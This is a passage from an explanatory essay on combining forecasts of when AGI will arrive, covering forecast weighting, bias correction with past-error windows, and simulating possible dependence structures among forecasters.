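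The evidence supports keeping the weights fairly close to equal unless there is a specific reason not to, such as knowing that one forecast copies another. With only four sources, she can investigate each such reason herself. The close links between LEAP's two groups are one such reason, but small differences between assumed correlations are not.

Bias correction helped most in Save's tests, but it is hard to apply to AGI forecasts. His experts answered many similar questions, so their past errors helped predict later ones. AI forecasters have a record on benchmarks and other near-term milestones, but their errors there may not resemble their errors about AGI. They also adjust their forecasts in response to their mistakes. The Metaculus median moved from 2033 to 2030 during 2026, so a decision maker who now subtracts a bias measured in 2025 might correct an error that the forecasters have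 already corrected.

Clemen and Winkler tried windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 past errors because older errors may come from a process that has since changed. This problem is more severe in AI, where the methods, the forecasters and the pace of progress have all changed within a few years, so even a long record might contain few relevant outcomes.

A method's average performance over hundreds of questions also means less to someone who faces only one. Reducing average error by a few percent would be worthwhile for a central bank that forecasts inflation every quarter, but for a planner preparing for a single AGI date, that improvement is tiny compared with the remaining uncertainty. The planner has more to gain from avoiding a forecast interval that is much too narrow.

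When forecasters probably depend on one another but nobody can measure how, Save suggests simulating several possible dependence structures and examining the spread of the results. This suits AGI forecasts better than trying to find the one correct matrix, because it doesn't require past outcomes. The structures should differ both in the size of the error that forecasters share and in how the forecasters are clustered.
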